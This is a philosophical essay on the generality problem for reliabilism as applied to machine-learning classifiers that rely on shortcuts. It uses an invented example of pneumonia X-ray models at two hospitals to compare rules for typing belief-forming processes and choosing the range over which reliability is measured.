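# The generality problem for reliabilism and classifiers that rely on shortcuts

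## Reliabilism, process types and classifiers that use shortcuts

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. According to its best-known member, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. Beliefs formed by looking at a nearby object in good light are therefore justified, while those formed by wishful thinking, which mostly leads to error, are not.

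The theory has a well-known difficulty called the generality problem. Every process that produces a belief fits many descriptions, some broad and some narrow, and the share of true beliefs depends on which description is used. Applying the theory requires a general rule for picking the relevant description, and philosophers have not agreed on one after more than forty years.

The generality problem matters in practice when a belief comes from a machine. Suppose a doctor runs a chest X-ray through a computer program, reads "pneumonia" on the screen and believes it. The program's makers report that it was right on 95% of the films in their test. To decide whether the doctor's belief is justified, a reliabilist has to find out whether 95% is the success rate of the process that produced it. Some programs reach such figures by responding to something in the corner of the film, away from the patient's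 lungs.

### Goldman's theory of justified belief

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) sought conditions that explain why we count some beliefs as justified and others not. He wanted to state them only in terms of truth, causes and frequencies, without words such as "warranted" or "has good grounds", which already contain the idea he was trying to explain.

Goldman began with principles that ignore where a belief came from. Under one of them, a belief is justified whenever its content could not possibly be false. As a counterexample, he imagined Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning or a hasty conjecture. Nelson's belief cannot be false, but it is still unjustified. Goldman concluded that it is unjustified because of how it was caused, and he asked what bad causes have in common. Confused reasoning, wishful thinking, emotional attachment,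 guesswork and hasty generalisation all tend to produce error a large part of the time, while ordinary perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection generally produce true beliefs. So he proposed that a belief's justification is a function of the reliability of the process that causes it, where reliability is, as a first approximation, a tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

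On Goldman's proposal, justification comes in degrees. A man who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpsed it far off, because quick and distant looks produce false beliefs more often. Goldman declined to say exactly how reliable a process has to be, but he did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also doesn't have to know that the belief is justified. On this view, a doctor who has no idea how the program works may still hold a justified belief, and feeling sure of the program is not enough to make a belief justified.

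Goldman treated beliefs that rest on other beliefs separately. Even sound reasoning can't be expected to yield truths from false premises, so he required only that such a process produce enough true outputs when its inputs are true, which he called conditional reliability, and that the input beliefs themselves be justified. In the doctor's case, the input is her belief that the screen reads "pneumonia", which she will hardly ever get wrong, and the output is her belief that the patient has pneumonia. If she always believes the screen, the conditional reliability of that step is the rate at which the program's outputs are correct. One can therefore discuss the success rate of a program and the success rate of a way of forming beliefs almost interchangeably.

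### One belief, many process types

The standard example of the generality problem comes from Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Smith, who has good eyesight and knows her trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple close by, and believes that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is plainly justified, and reliabilism counts it as justified only if the process that caused it is reliable. Light travelled from the tree to her eyes, and events in her optic nerves and brain then produced the belief. This particular chain of events is a process token. It happened only once, so it has no obvious success rate. A process type, which is a repeatable kind of process to which a token belongs, can have a success rate. As Goldman remarks, only types have statistical properties such as producing truth 80% of the time.

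Smith's token process belongs to many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of judging that a maple is near from a characteristically maple-like visual experience, which is much more reliable. It is also a case of telling a tree's species from the shape of a leaf. Because Smith saw the tree through a window pane, it is even a case of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally bad at. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism has no consequences for Smith's belief, or anyone else's, until someone specifies which type has to be reliable. The generality problem is the problem of finding a general rule that specifies this type.

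Goldman had already noticed that a process type can be so narrow that it has only one instance. An entry on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, gives an example. A man believes that he is looking at a computer. His belief is moderately justified if reliability is measured for visual perception in general, and highly justified if it is measured for visual perception under favourable conditions. If the type is narrowed to visual perception under favourable conditions at this very place and time, his belief is the only instance, so it is impeccably justified as long as it is true.

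Feldman (1985), in *Reliability and Justification*, identified a danger at each end of such a series. Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, gives both of them worked examples. The single-case problem arises when the relevant type has only one token. Kampa's instance is the inference that one is writing this essay on January 1 at noon, with "this essay" naming one particular essay. The inference is correct, so its type has a perfect record, and the theory makes the belief perfectly justified, which it is not. Had the inference been wrong, its type would have been perfectly unreliable. (Goldman adds a condition here. The all-or-nothing result follows only if reliability is a matter of what actually happens. If it includes what would happen in merely possible repetitions, a process that occurs once could have a rate of 70%.)

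The no-distinction problem arises when process types are too broad. If the type is "inferring", its tokens include the sensible inference that one is writing a paper, but also hasty generalisations and the fallacy of inferring the antecedent of a conditional from its consequent. A type has a single success rate, so reliabilism would count all these beliefs as equally justified, which they are not.

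Besides avoiding both dangers, a solution must meet three conditions that Conee and Feldman set. One is that the rule must be principled. They compare talk of "the relevant type" with the claim that a horse won its race because it was "the suitable type" of horse. That claim has no content if the speaker decides case by case what makes a horse suitable, already knowing the winners. In a passage that Bishop quotes, Feldman notes that a defender of reliabilism can describe each process so that the theory seems right, and a critic can describe it so that the theory seems wrong. A principled rule may still be vague, since "justified" may be vague too, but it has to pick out a type wherever there is a definite fact about justification.

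The rule must also give defensible verdicts. It is easy to write a rule that assigns some type to every token, but most such rules produce theories that nobody would accept. The reliability of the chosen types must roughly match how well justified the beliefs are.

Finally, the rule must remain true to reliabilism, so it has to pick out types in terms that do not presuppose a judgement about justification. Conee and Feldman want to exclude a rule that recognises just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". Beliefs of the first type are mostly true, so the verdicts would be sensible. But they would depend entirely on what counts as adequate evidence, which would make the theory a theory of evidence stated in reliabilist terms.

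Conee and Feldman looked for such a rule in common sense, in science and in the context of the speaker, found none, and called the prospects "worse than bleak". Kampa thinks there is an answer and offers a statistical rule.

### Over which cases

Choosing a type for Smith's process, such as identifying trees by sight, does not fix a success rate, because people identify trees by sight at noon and at dusk, in their own gardens and abroad, sober and drunk. Conee and Feldman hold that the reliabilist has the separate task of specifying which situations of the type's operation determine whether it is reliable. A process type's range of evaluation is the set of cases over which its success rate is counted. The type and the range together fix the reference class, and the reliability figure is the share of true beliefs in that class.

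To specify the situations in which a process type must be reliable, Conee and Feldman borrow a formula from the philosopher William Alston. It counts a process type as reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of situations like those we typically encounter. They call the formula sensible but list its problems in a note. It doesn't specify whether "we" means all of humanity, all sentient life on earth, or sentient life anywhere, or which situations are typical. Perception during space travel may be atypical, but perhaps not if space travel becomes common, and it is unclear whether situations of fatigue, drunkenness and excitement are atypical. People may also be specially perceptive in rare emergencies, so a formula restricted to typical situations could misjudge some of their best beliefs. Conee and Feldman don't try to solve these problems because they think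 the choice of type defeats the theory anyway, but a reader who is more hopeful about types has to address them.

Goldman also deliberately left the range open. A "tendency" to produce truth could mean the actual long-run frequency or what would happen in possible situations that never arise. He thought our ordinary idea of justification was vague between the two, but that this does little harm. We mostly assume that the rate we have observed would roughly hold both in the long run and in realistic situations that happen not to occur, so we don't try to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* makes a related distinction between local reliability, which is success in scenarios linked to the one at hand, and global reliability, which is success across all or many applications of the process.

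Type and range are separate choices, but narrowing one can often have the same effect as narrowing the other. For example, counting only sunny afternoons for the type "identifying trees by sight" gives the same judgements, and so the same percentage, as counting every occasion on which anybody does it for the narrower type "identifying trees by sight on a sunny afternoon".

### Classifiers, test sets and shortcuts

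A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers of modern classifiers collect examples with known labels instead of writing the classification rule themselves. They split the examples at random into a training set and a test set. A learning procedure adjusts the program until its outputs on the training set mostly match the labels. The developers then run the program on the test set, which was not used in the adjusting, and report its accuracy, the share of outputs that match the correct labels. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same source, called the test distribution.

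Testing a program on new examples of the same kind catches one that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a simple neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where stars and moons appear rather than their shapes.

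At least three rules would have passed the original test: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Distinguishing these rules requires pictures that differ systematically from the training data, not more test pictures from the same source. Researchers call such pictures out-of-distribution data. Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it solves the training set and the ordinary test set but fails on out-of-distribution data. They contrast it with the intended solution, which also works on out-of-distribution data. The feature that such a rule uses is also called a shortcut, and this is the most convenient use of the word. In this sense, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data a model was built on but not in other settings where the model is meant to work. Older names for much the same thing include dataset bias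 and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

Shortcuts can arise even when data are collected carefully. Cows usually stand on grass, so in most collections of photographs grass predicts "cow", and a classifier that relies on grass fails when the cow is on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not remove the problem, because they also have systematic biases. They give the example of a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals new to it. The classifier had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so the hospital alone predicted pneumonia reasonably well.

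A more formal definition appears in Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part and compare two distributions, one for training and one for deployment. Write y for the correct answer. In training, the spurious part adds information about y beyond what the core part gives:

P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core).

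In deployment it adds none, and the two sides are equal. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on the spurious part.

They trained models to predict which of two search programs would do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. In one pair, both programs use only which of two points is lower, not how much lower it is. The researchers could therefore stretch and squeeze the heights, keeping their order, without changing what either program does or which prediction was right. A model with all the usual features scored 0.85 on the original landscapes and 0.23 on the stretched ones, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. Part of the 0.85 had therefore come from information that had no bearing on the answer but still raised the score on the ordinary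 test.

A classifier does not always learn a shortcut that its training data offer. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five misleading cues in the training data of audio classifiers, which came to depend on four of them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a small neural network, gives some idea of when to expect such dependence. In that network, the easy misleading cue competes with the real signal during training and eventually suppresses it, and the cue inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. A cue's presence in the data is therefore a reason to suspect that a classifier uses it, but finding out whether it does requires examining the classifier.

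Both definitions of a shortcut mention two sets of cases, one where the feature predicts the label and one where it does not. Calling a feature a shortcut therefore requires choosing a second set, which is a choice of range. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

### The marker model and the lung model

An invented example lets us test rules on exact numbers. Two hospitals, A and B, each have 1,000 chest films. Some films have a small marker in one corner, printed by the X-ray machine, that has no medical meaning. Developers build two classifiers using earlier films from hospital A and test them on that hospital's 1,000 films. The marker model outputs "pneumonia" exactly when the marker is present. The lung model responds to the appearance of the lungs, and at either hospital it is right for 90% of patients with pneumonia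 and 90% of those without it.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Films with pneumonia | 500 | 100 |
| Films without pneumonia | 500 | 900 |
| Films with pneumonia that carry the marker | 475 | 60 |
| Films without pneumonia that carry the marker | 25 | 360 |
| Marker model: correct on films with pneumonia | 475 | 60 |
| Marker model: correct on films without pneumonia | 475 | 540 |
| **Marker model: accuracy** | **95%** | **60%** |
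| Lung model: correct on films with pneumonia | 450 | 90 |
| Lung model: correct on films without pneumonia | 450 | 810 |
| **Lung model: accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** |

A developer who looked only at the test set would choose the marker model. At hospital B, that model is wrong on 400 films out of 1,000, and the lung model on 100. The marker is still weakly predictive at hospital B, where it appears on 60% of the films with pneumonia and 40% of the others. Under the stricter definition of Tanaka and colleagues, the marker would be a spurious feature only if the state of the lungs accounted for this link between the marker and pneumonia. It fits the looser description from Geirhos and colleagues, provided the model is meant to work at hospital B.

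Goldman's vagueness about reliability, usually harmless, also causes a problem here. He could leave open whether reliability means the observed frequency or the frequency in other realistic situations because we ordinarily expect the two to agree. Hospital B is clearly a realistic situation, yet the frequency there differs from the observed one by 35 percentage points.

Suppose a doctor at hospital B believes that a patient has pneumonia because the marker model's output was "pneumonia". She looked at one film and formed her belief through one process token, but the reliability assigned to that token depends on the choice of type and range. If the type is believing the marker model, the resulting beliefs are true for 1,550 of the 2,000 films from both hospitals, or 77.5%, but for only 60% of the films from hospital B. If the type is believing the marker model when its output is "pneumonia",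 60 of the 420 such outputs at hospital B are correct, or about 14%.

Arguments over the reliability of classifiers usually concern the range of cases to count, and three candidates are common. The first is the test distribution, on which the marker model scores 95%. The second is the deployment population, the cases on which people actually use the classifier. If only hospital B uses the marker model, the figure is 60%. The third and widest is the set of plausible inputs, those the classifier could reasonably be given, whether or not anyone gives them. It might include a film from hospital A with the marker painted out. Choosing a range does not settle which type of process the doctor's token belongs to. A badly chosen range can also cause problems that resemble Feldman's two dangers. The classifier is trivially reliable if the range is drawn around the cases it gets right, and trivially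 unreliable if the range includes cases so remote that no classifier would pass.

As with the trees, a narrower type can often replace a narrower range. We get 60% if we take the type "believing the marker model" and count only hospital B, or if we take the type "believing the marker model at hospital B" and count every case. The reference class is the same 1,000 films either way. But this replacement is not always possible, because Goldman decided, with some hesitation, to count only events within the believer's nervous system as part of a process. If two hospitals have identical screens and a doctor treats them alike, nothing in her nervous system differs between hospital A and hospital B, so the type cannot include the hospital's name. The type could include it if she believed the screen at hospital A but checked every film herself at hospital B, since she would then be doing two different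 things.

Under Goldman's restriction, the two models do not give the doctor two types of process, because if she sees only the word "pneumonia", she goes through the same mental steps whether the marker model or the lung model produced it. The gap between 60% and 90% at hospital B then has to come in through the range, as a difference between occasions when she is using one program and occasions when she is using the other. A reliabilist who finds this absurd can count the program as part of the process, which puts the models in different types. But describing the better type as "believing a classifier that responds to the right feature" comes close to the use of "adequate evidence" that Conee and Feldman ruled out, because "right" is a word of approval. The reliabilist can define a right feature in permitted terms, as one that continues to predict the label in other settings, but specifying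 those settings means choosing a range.

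## Describing the process that produced the belief

A reliabilist who wants to assess the doctor's belief has to name the process that produced it, and the belief's history includes several candidates. Developers ran a training procedure on films from hospital A to produce a trained model, a fixed program that always returns the same output for the same film. The model gets from film to output by some method, which we can call its learned algorithm. The marker model's algorithm is to check one corner of the film for a marker. After the model ran, the word "pneumonia" appeared on a screen, and the doctor, who habitually believes what she reads there, formed her belief. Other people may also have contributed, such as a radiologist who rereads some of the films. The process could therefore be the training procedure, the trained model, the learned algorithm, the doctor's habit, or the whole arrangement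 of model and people.

Retraining can change some of these candidates and not others. If the developers retrain the marker model on new films from hospital A and it still relies on the marker, the hospital has a new trained model with the old algorithm. If the retrained model relies on the lungs instead, the algorithm has changed but the training procedure has not. The doctor's habit may be the same in both cases, because she sees only a word on a screen.

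Philosophers had unaided believers in mind, such as Smith looking at her maple, when they devised most of the rules for choosing a type. The rules therefore deal mainly with the doctor's part of the process.

### What the believer responds to

In *How to Think about Reliability*, Alston (1995) rejected an assumption behind the generality problem, that no psychological fact singles out one type for each token process. A person belongs to countless classes, including objects that weigh more than ten pounds, but being human is fundamental to what a person is because it is a person's natural kind. Alston thought that each belief-forming process also has something like a natural kind.

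To find the type, Alston confined the process to its last stage, when an experience or some existing beliefs give rise to a new belief in the believer's mind. He held that each such step follows a mathematical function that takes certain features of the input and returns a belief. Someone who recognises a maple responds to some of its shapes and colours. If the tree had looked larger or its bark rougher, the belief would have been the same, so the function does not use size or bark texture. The type consists of all the belief formations that follow the same function. Alston also treated reliability as a disposition, like the elasticity of a rubber band that nobody ever stretches, and so avoided the single-case problem.

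Conee and Feldman replied that a token process belongs to many natural kinds at once. A typical visual process is electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual, and these are all respectable scientific kinds with different rates of success. They argued that focusing on function doesn't help, because a process carries out many functions at once. When a pot of water boils at sea level, for example, the event is a case of bringing water to the boil at that pressure, of bringing water to the boil, and of bringing a liquid to the boil. All three descriptions are true, and nothing singles one out as the real one.

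The doctor's case supports them. She is disposed to believe that a patient has pneumonia when the program's output is "pneumonia". That disposition is part of a broader one, to believe whatever output the program gives, which may be part of a still broader one, to believe the results of any medical device in the hospital. All of them were active when she formed her belief. If she uses the marker model at hospital B, the narrowest disposition leads to a true belief about 14% of the time and the next one 60% of the time. The broadest might do so more often than either, if the other devices are good.

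Alston could choose the narrowest type, since he thought that most perceptual functions are very specific. Conee and Feldman consider a version of his view on which any difference in the causally active features or the resulting belief makes for a different type of process. They object with a case in which Smith and Jones both identify an elm by the tiny notches along the edge of a leaf. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six and gets nine, which he has arbitrarily decided is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves that look like this, so both types are thoroughly reliable, and the theory implies that Jones's belief is as well justified as Smith's. A rule this narrow leaves out the steps between input and belief, which are what process reliabilism is supposed to be about.

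Juan Comesaña proposed a closely related rule in 2006. For a belief that p, held on the basis of evidence e, the relevant type is believing that p on the basis of e. The rule appeals to reliabilists because their opponents also need an account of what a belief is based on, to distinguish someone who thinks a suspect guilty because of the evidence from someone who has the same evidence but believes it out of spite. If the opponents may use that relation, so may reliabilists. Lyons objects in *Algorithm and Parameters* that the rule, like the narrow version of Alston's, ignores how the mind gets from e to p.

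Comesaña's rule separates the two outputs of a classifier, because "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are different evidence for different beliefs. On the films from the two hospitals, the rates are these:

| Type | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Believing "pneumonia" because the marker model's output is "pneumonia" | 475 of 500 (95%) | 60 of 420 (14%) |
| Believing "no pneumonia" because the marker model's output is "no pneumonia" | 475 of 500 (95%) | 540 of 580 (93%) |
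| Believing "pneumonia" because the lung model's output is "pneumonia" | 450 of 500 (90%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Believing "no pneumonia" because the lung model's output is "no pneumonia" | 450 of 500 (90%) | 810 of 820 (99%) |

The marker model's 60% at hospital B therefore combines two very different rates. The 93% is only slightly better than the 90% a doctor would get by ignoring the program and always believing "no pneumonia", since 90% of the patients there do not have it. The lung model is 90% accurate at hospital B, but its "pneumonia" outputs are right only half the time. Pneumonia is so rare there that the model gives as many false alarms, 90 among the 900 patients without the disease, as true detections.

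Comesaña's rule goes wrong for beliefs whose truth does not vary from one occasion to the next. The belief that Obama was president of the United States in 2013 is true whenever anyone holds it, so believing it on the basis of a dream, or on any other basis, is a perfectly reliable type. A reliabilist can avoid this result by counting possible situations in which somebody else was president, but must then specify which possible situations count, and that is no easier than choosing a type. In the doctor's case, whether the problem arises depends on how we word her belief. We got 14% by using "This patient has pneumonia", which is true of some patients and false of others. If we use "Mr Brown had pneumonia on 3 March" instead, the belief is either always true or always false, so believing it because of the program's output is a type with a rate of 100% or 0%.

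### Everyday names for processes

Perhaps people already share a way of classifying processes, and the reliabilist only has to find out what it is. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, argued that whether they do is partly an empirical question that philosophers cannot settle by debate. As he reads them, Conee and Feldman expect people to agree about whether a belief is justified but to disagree about whether it was reliably formed, unless someone has mentioned a type of process. Olsson expected people to agree about both.

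*A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson, 2016) described an experiment in which two groups would watch the same film clips of people forming beliefs. One group would judge whether each person's belief is justified, and the other whether the person acquired it reliably. A close match between the groups' answers would support reliabilism as an account of the everyday concept of justification. Widely varying answers about reliability would count against it.

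His optimism came from psychological research on categories by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues. People who are shown a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair, not a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. The word "chair" lets us infer a lot about the object (it has a seat and a back, and you can sit on it), while "furniture" lets us infer hardly anything and "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair". The natural category is the most inclusive one whose members share many such attributes. By the same reasoning, people should describe Smith as seeing a tree, not as perceiving or seeing clearly.

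Martin Jönsson then ran experiments along these lines. According to Olsson, people agreed to a significant extent about how to classify belief-forming processes, and for some examples they agreed completely. Their ratings of reliability also correlated strongly with their ratings of justification. This is good evidence that people share types for belief-forming processes. But Jönsson used everyday scenarios, and people answered with plain verbs such as seeing and hearing. We can only guess what they would call the doctor's process, though "going by the computer" seems likely.

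Olsson developed a rule for refining such answers in reply to an objection from Goldman. Seeing a person is normally a reliable way to identify her, but it is unreliable when something is in the way, unless the obstacle hides only her body and not her face. Under Olsson's rule, we start with the narrowest category that people are considering, check whether it is reliable, and move up to the broadest category with the same result. If only her body is hidden, the type is "seeing" and the belief is justified. If her face is hidden too, the type is "occluded seeing" and the belief is not justified.

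For the doctor at hospital B, this makes the verdict depend on which categories people have thought of. Suppose they know only that the program scored 95% in its test, and they consider "going by a computer" and "going by this program" and take both to be reliable. The type is then "going by a computer", and the doctor's belief is justified. Now someone who knows about the 60% adds the category "going by this program at hospital B". This narrowest category is unreliable and becomes the type, so the belief is unjustified, although nothing about the doctor, the program or the hospital has changed. Jönsson's own formulation explicitly includes this kind of dependence, since it makes justification relative to the person judging and uses the reliability that this person estimates.

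Lyons objects that how people judge whether a belief is justified may have little to do with whether it is. Lyons also objects that unless there is a limit on how narrow the categories can be, the narrowest one will contain only the belief in question, which brings back the single-case problem. Olsson expects that in practice people soon stop inventing finer categories. That is plausible, but they could stop before anyone has thought to ask about hospital B.

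### The steps in the believer's mind

Lyons's own rule is to classify a process by its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure it uses to get from inputs to outputs. We can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by repeated addition, or by long multiplication, which are three algorithms for one task. Cognitive psychologists already classify mental processes this way. For instance, they distinguish two ways people read a word aloud, retrieving the whole word from memory and converting its letters into sounds.

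Classifying processes by algorithm alone is too coarse for a theory of justification, because a drunk person may reason by the same steps as a sober one and make more mistakes. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are psychological variables, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina, whose effects on processing follow psychological laws. Two token processes belong to the same type if and only if they have the same complete algorithm and the same parameter values.

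To prevent the types from shrinking to single cases, Lyons counts recognising dogs and recognising cats as different algorithms only if brain damage could knock out one and leave the other. For the same reason, a variable is a parameter only if it figures in a psychological law, and there are presumably no laws about vision on Tuesdays or about true beliefs as such. Some results are surprising. If someone identifies all birds by a single algorithm and, without knowing it, does much better with some species than with others, Lyons's rule makes all her bird beliefs equally justified. He defends this by comparing her with a person who "multiplies" by adding the two numbers. That person gets 2 × 2 right, but the belief that the answer is 4 is as unjustified as the other beliefs the method produces.

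On this rule, the doctor's process is reading a word and accepting it. Its parameters include her attention and how well the output fits her existing beliefs. Which program she uses matters only if some attitude towards it changes how readily she accepts its output. Lyons treats a man who believes what he sees on a television channel in the same way. A special affinity for the channel is part of the man's process, but the channel's name is not.

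The rules of Comesaña, Olsson and Lyons differ a good deal, but all three put the doctor's beliefs about very different films into one type. Comesaña's rule separates the two outputs, but the word "pneumonia" is the same evidence whichever film produced it. Olsson's rule relies on everyday speech, in which she got the belief from the computer each time. By Lyons's rule, she reads and accepts the output in the same way each time, because she cannot see which films are unusual. So when the doctor has only the output to go on, these rules don't give the reliabilist a narrower type, such as believing the program about films from hospital B. The type remains something like "believing this system's output", and, as under Goldman's restriction, only the range can separate the good occasions from the bad. James Beebe's statistical rule would supply a narrower type, because it divides a type by every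 factor that alters the chance of a true belief.

Lyons's type is arguably broader still, because the doctor may accept every result on her screen in the same frame of mind. Suppose that at hospital B she reads 9,000 laboratory results, 99% of them correct, in the same way she reads the marker model's 1,000 outputs. Of her 10,000 beliefs, 8,910 + 600 = 9,510 are true, so the process type has a rate of 95.1%. The accurate laboratory results thus raise the rate assigned to her belief that a patient has pneumonia. Lyons welcomes a similar effect in the well-known example of Henry, who looks at a real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. Lyons thinks that Henry's belief is justified, since the process by which he recognises barns also recognises silos, sheds and tractors, and the fakes hardly lower its overall rate. If justification is about how well the believer's mind is working, the doctor's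 belief should count as justified too. But then we learn very little from a belief's being justified about whether the marker model can be trusted, which is what most people who ask about the doctor want to know.

### The algorithm inside the model

The argument for one broad type is based on comparing different uses of a single system, and one model does run the same algorithm on every film. But if we count the program as part of the process, the marker model and the lung model belong to different types, as we saw. Lyons's rule, applied to the program as well as to its user, supports this because the two models run different algorithms. His damage test supports it too, since disabling whatever detects the marker would leave the marker model with nothing to base its output on and would not affect the lung model. The gap between 60% and 90% at hospital B is then a difference between types,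 and we no longer have to explain it by a choice of range.

Lyons's parameters are also useful for describing a classifier that combines several cues. In human depth perception, the visual system estimates distance from several cues and adds the estimates, giving some more weight than others. Lyons counts this weighting as a parameter. A classifier could similarly add a score for the marker to a score for the lungs. Shifting the weight towards the marker would produce a series of types, from the lung model to the marker model.

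Lyons probably could not accept this extension. He wants justification to depend on how a conclusion was actually reached, and the marker model reaches its conclusions in the wrong way, much like the person who multiplies by adding. He does leave room for processes that span more than one person, as Sanford Goldberg holds about testimony. A speaker's mental steps might then be part of the process behind a hearer's belief, and perhaps a program's steps could be too. But when Lyons works out the theory in detail, he assumes for illustration that processes lie wholly inside the believer, which excludes the program.

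Lyons's rule is principled because he takes his algorithms and laws from cognitive psychology, which sorted mental processes for its own purposes. A more serious difficulty is that no equally settled science sorts the algorithms that classifiers learn. Two neural networks of the same design perform the same multiplications and additions and differ only in their stored numbers, so at that level they run the same algorithm. They run different algorithms when we describe one as checking for a marker and the other as examining the lungs. Lyons asks for a complete description, from the overall task down to the steps that the hardware performs directly, so the higher level should count. But identifying what happens at that level in a real network takes research, and investigators can disagree about the result. Extending Lyons's rule to classifiers is faithful to the reason for the rule, but it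 gives up the independent classification that protected the rule from the charge of being tailored to the desired verdicts.

Even if we accept it, naming the algorithm does not tell us whether the marker model's figure is 95% or 60%. Let π be the share of films with pneumonia, s the share of those films that carry the marker, and t the share of the remaining films that do not carry it. The marker model's accuracy is

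πs + (1 − π)t.

At hospital A this is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.95, and at hospital B it is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.60. The algorithm determines the formula, and so which facts about a hospital matter, but we still have to choose the set of films that gives the values of π, s and t. The lung model's accuracy follows a similar formula, in which s and t are the shares of patients with and without pneumonia that it classifies correctly. Both shares are 0.9 at each hospital, so its accuracy is 90% at either one, whatever the value of π.

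We cannot treat the hospital as a parameter either. In Lyons's theory, dim light can change the type of a visual process because it changes what the visual system has to work with, such as the contrast of the image. Moving the marker model from hospital A to hospital B changes only how often the marker goes with pneumonia, not how the model handles a film.

Like Conee and Feldman, Lyons treats the choice of environment as a separate question. He sets it aside, noting that reliabilists disagree about it. Some count the environment where the process is used, which would give 60% for our doctor. Others count the environment for which the process was designed, which would give 95% if the developers were designing only for hospital A.

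### Typing by training procedure or test score

Lyons also sets aside the question of how far back in time a process reaches, including whether an acquired skill must come from a reliable way of acquiring skills. For a classifier, this is a question about its training procedure. A hospital considering a program can usually find out how the developers trained it and how it scored on the test set, even when nobody knows what algorithm it learned. It would therefore be convenient if either the training procedure or the test score could serve as the process type.

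Models trained on the same data can get nearly the same test score and still learn different things, a problem machine learning researchers call underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, published in 2022 by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, describes experiments in which sets of models were trained by a single procedure, changing only details such as the random numbers from which training starts. The models in each set scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, which are sets of examples chosen to probe a particular weakness. The researchers found this in several fields, including the classification of photographs and medical images.

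Suppose that a developer runs one procedure ten times and gets the marker model six times and the lung model four times. At hospital B, the type "believing a model that this procedure produced" has a reliability of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 90% = 72%. But each doctor's program is right either 60% of the time (the marker model) or 90% of the time (the lung model), so the average overstates the marker model's reliability by including the lung model's successes. Typing by test score has the same problem, because both models scored at least 90% at hospital A and so both fall under the type "believing a model that scored at least 90% in its test".

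Typing by training procedure is less misleading when every run learns the same thing. This happens in a small neural network that researchers analysed in 2026, when the misleading cue predicts the label as strongly as possible. If that result carries over to larger networks, training on such data would produce shortcut models on nearly every run, and the procedure's reliability rate would be a fair guide to the reliability of each model. But a buyer would have to know that the cue was in the data, and a description of the procedure need not mention it.

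### Reviewers, retrieval and tools

Other people or programs often handle a classifier's output before anyone believes it. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, discusses language models and proposes that we assess the whole arrangement at work for a particular task, including the model and any prompts, records, tools, checkers and reviewers. The arrangement needs a boundary, because otherwise every program would get credit for the whole of human science. Reynolds makes the boundary causal, so anything that cannot affect the output is excluded. A radiologist who rereads films before the result goes out is part of the arrangement, but an unopened textbook in the hospital library is not.

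The choice can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose that a radiologist at hospital B rereads every film that the marker model labels "pneumonia", gets 95% of these films right, and passes the final result to the doctor. Of the 420 films, 399 now have the correct result. The 540 correct "no pneumonia" outputs are unchanged, so the model and radiologist together are right on 939 films out of 1,000, or 94%, although the model alone is right on 60%. At hospital A, the same review would leave the accuracy at 95%, because the model's "pneumonia" outputs there are already right 95% of the time. If the doctor sees only the final result, her mental steps are the same with or without the radiologist, so applying Lyons's rule to her alone reveals no difference.

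Language models add to the ways the process can be described. A developer can connect one to a retrieval system, which finds documents and adds them to the model's input, or let it run code and revise its answer when the code fails. Reynolds compares two processes that could produce the statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. One is a calibrated assay with logs and standards that could expose an error. The other is a model working from text alone, which produces the number because such numbers are common in texts of that kind. The statement is true under the same conditions whichever process produced it.

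Reynolds predicts that each addition will help only with the tasks that need it. For instance, retrieval should help most where the model lacks access to records, and comparing several of its own answers should help most where the problem is inconsistency. Reynolds offers these predictions for testing, and they may turn out to be wrong. If they are right, "believing this language model" has no useful single reliability rate, since the rate depends on the task and on which additions are in place. Four optional additions, each present or absent, make sixteen arrangements even before counting differences between tasks. A product's name also doesn't settle which arrangement a user is dealing with. If the system looks up documents for one question but not for the next, two beliefs that the same person forms a minute apart, with the same trust, come from different arrangements.

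## Measuring reliability on the test distribution

A developer who reports that the marker model is 95% accurate has already chosen to evaluate it on the test distribution. Machine learning papers usually report accuracy on that distribution, so a reliabilist who makes the same choice at least has plenty of data.

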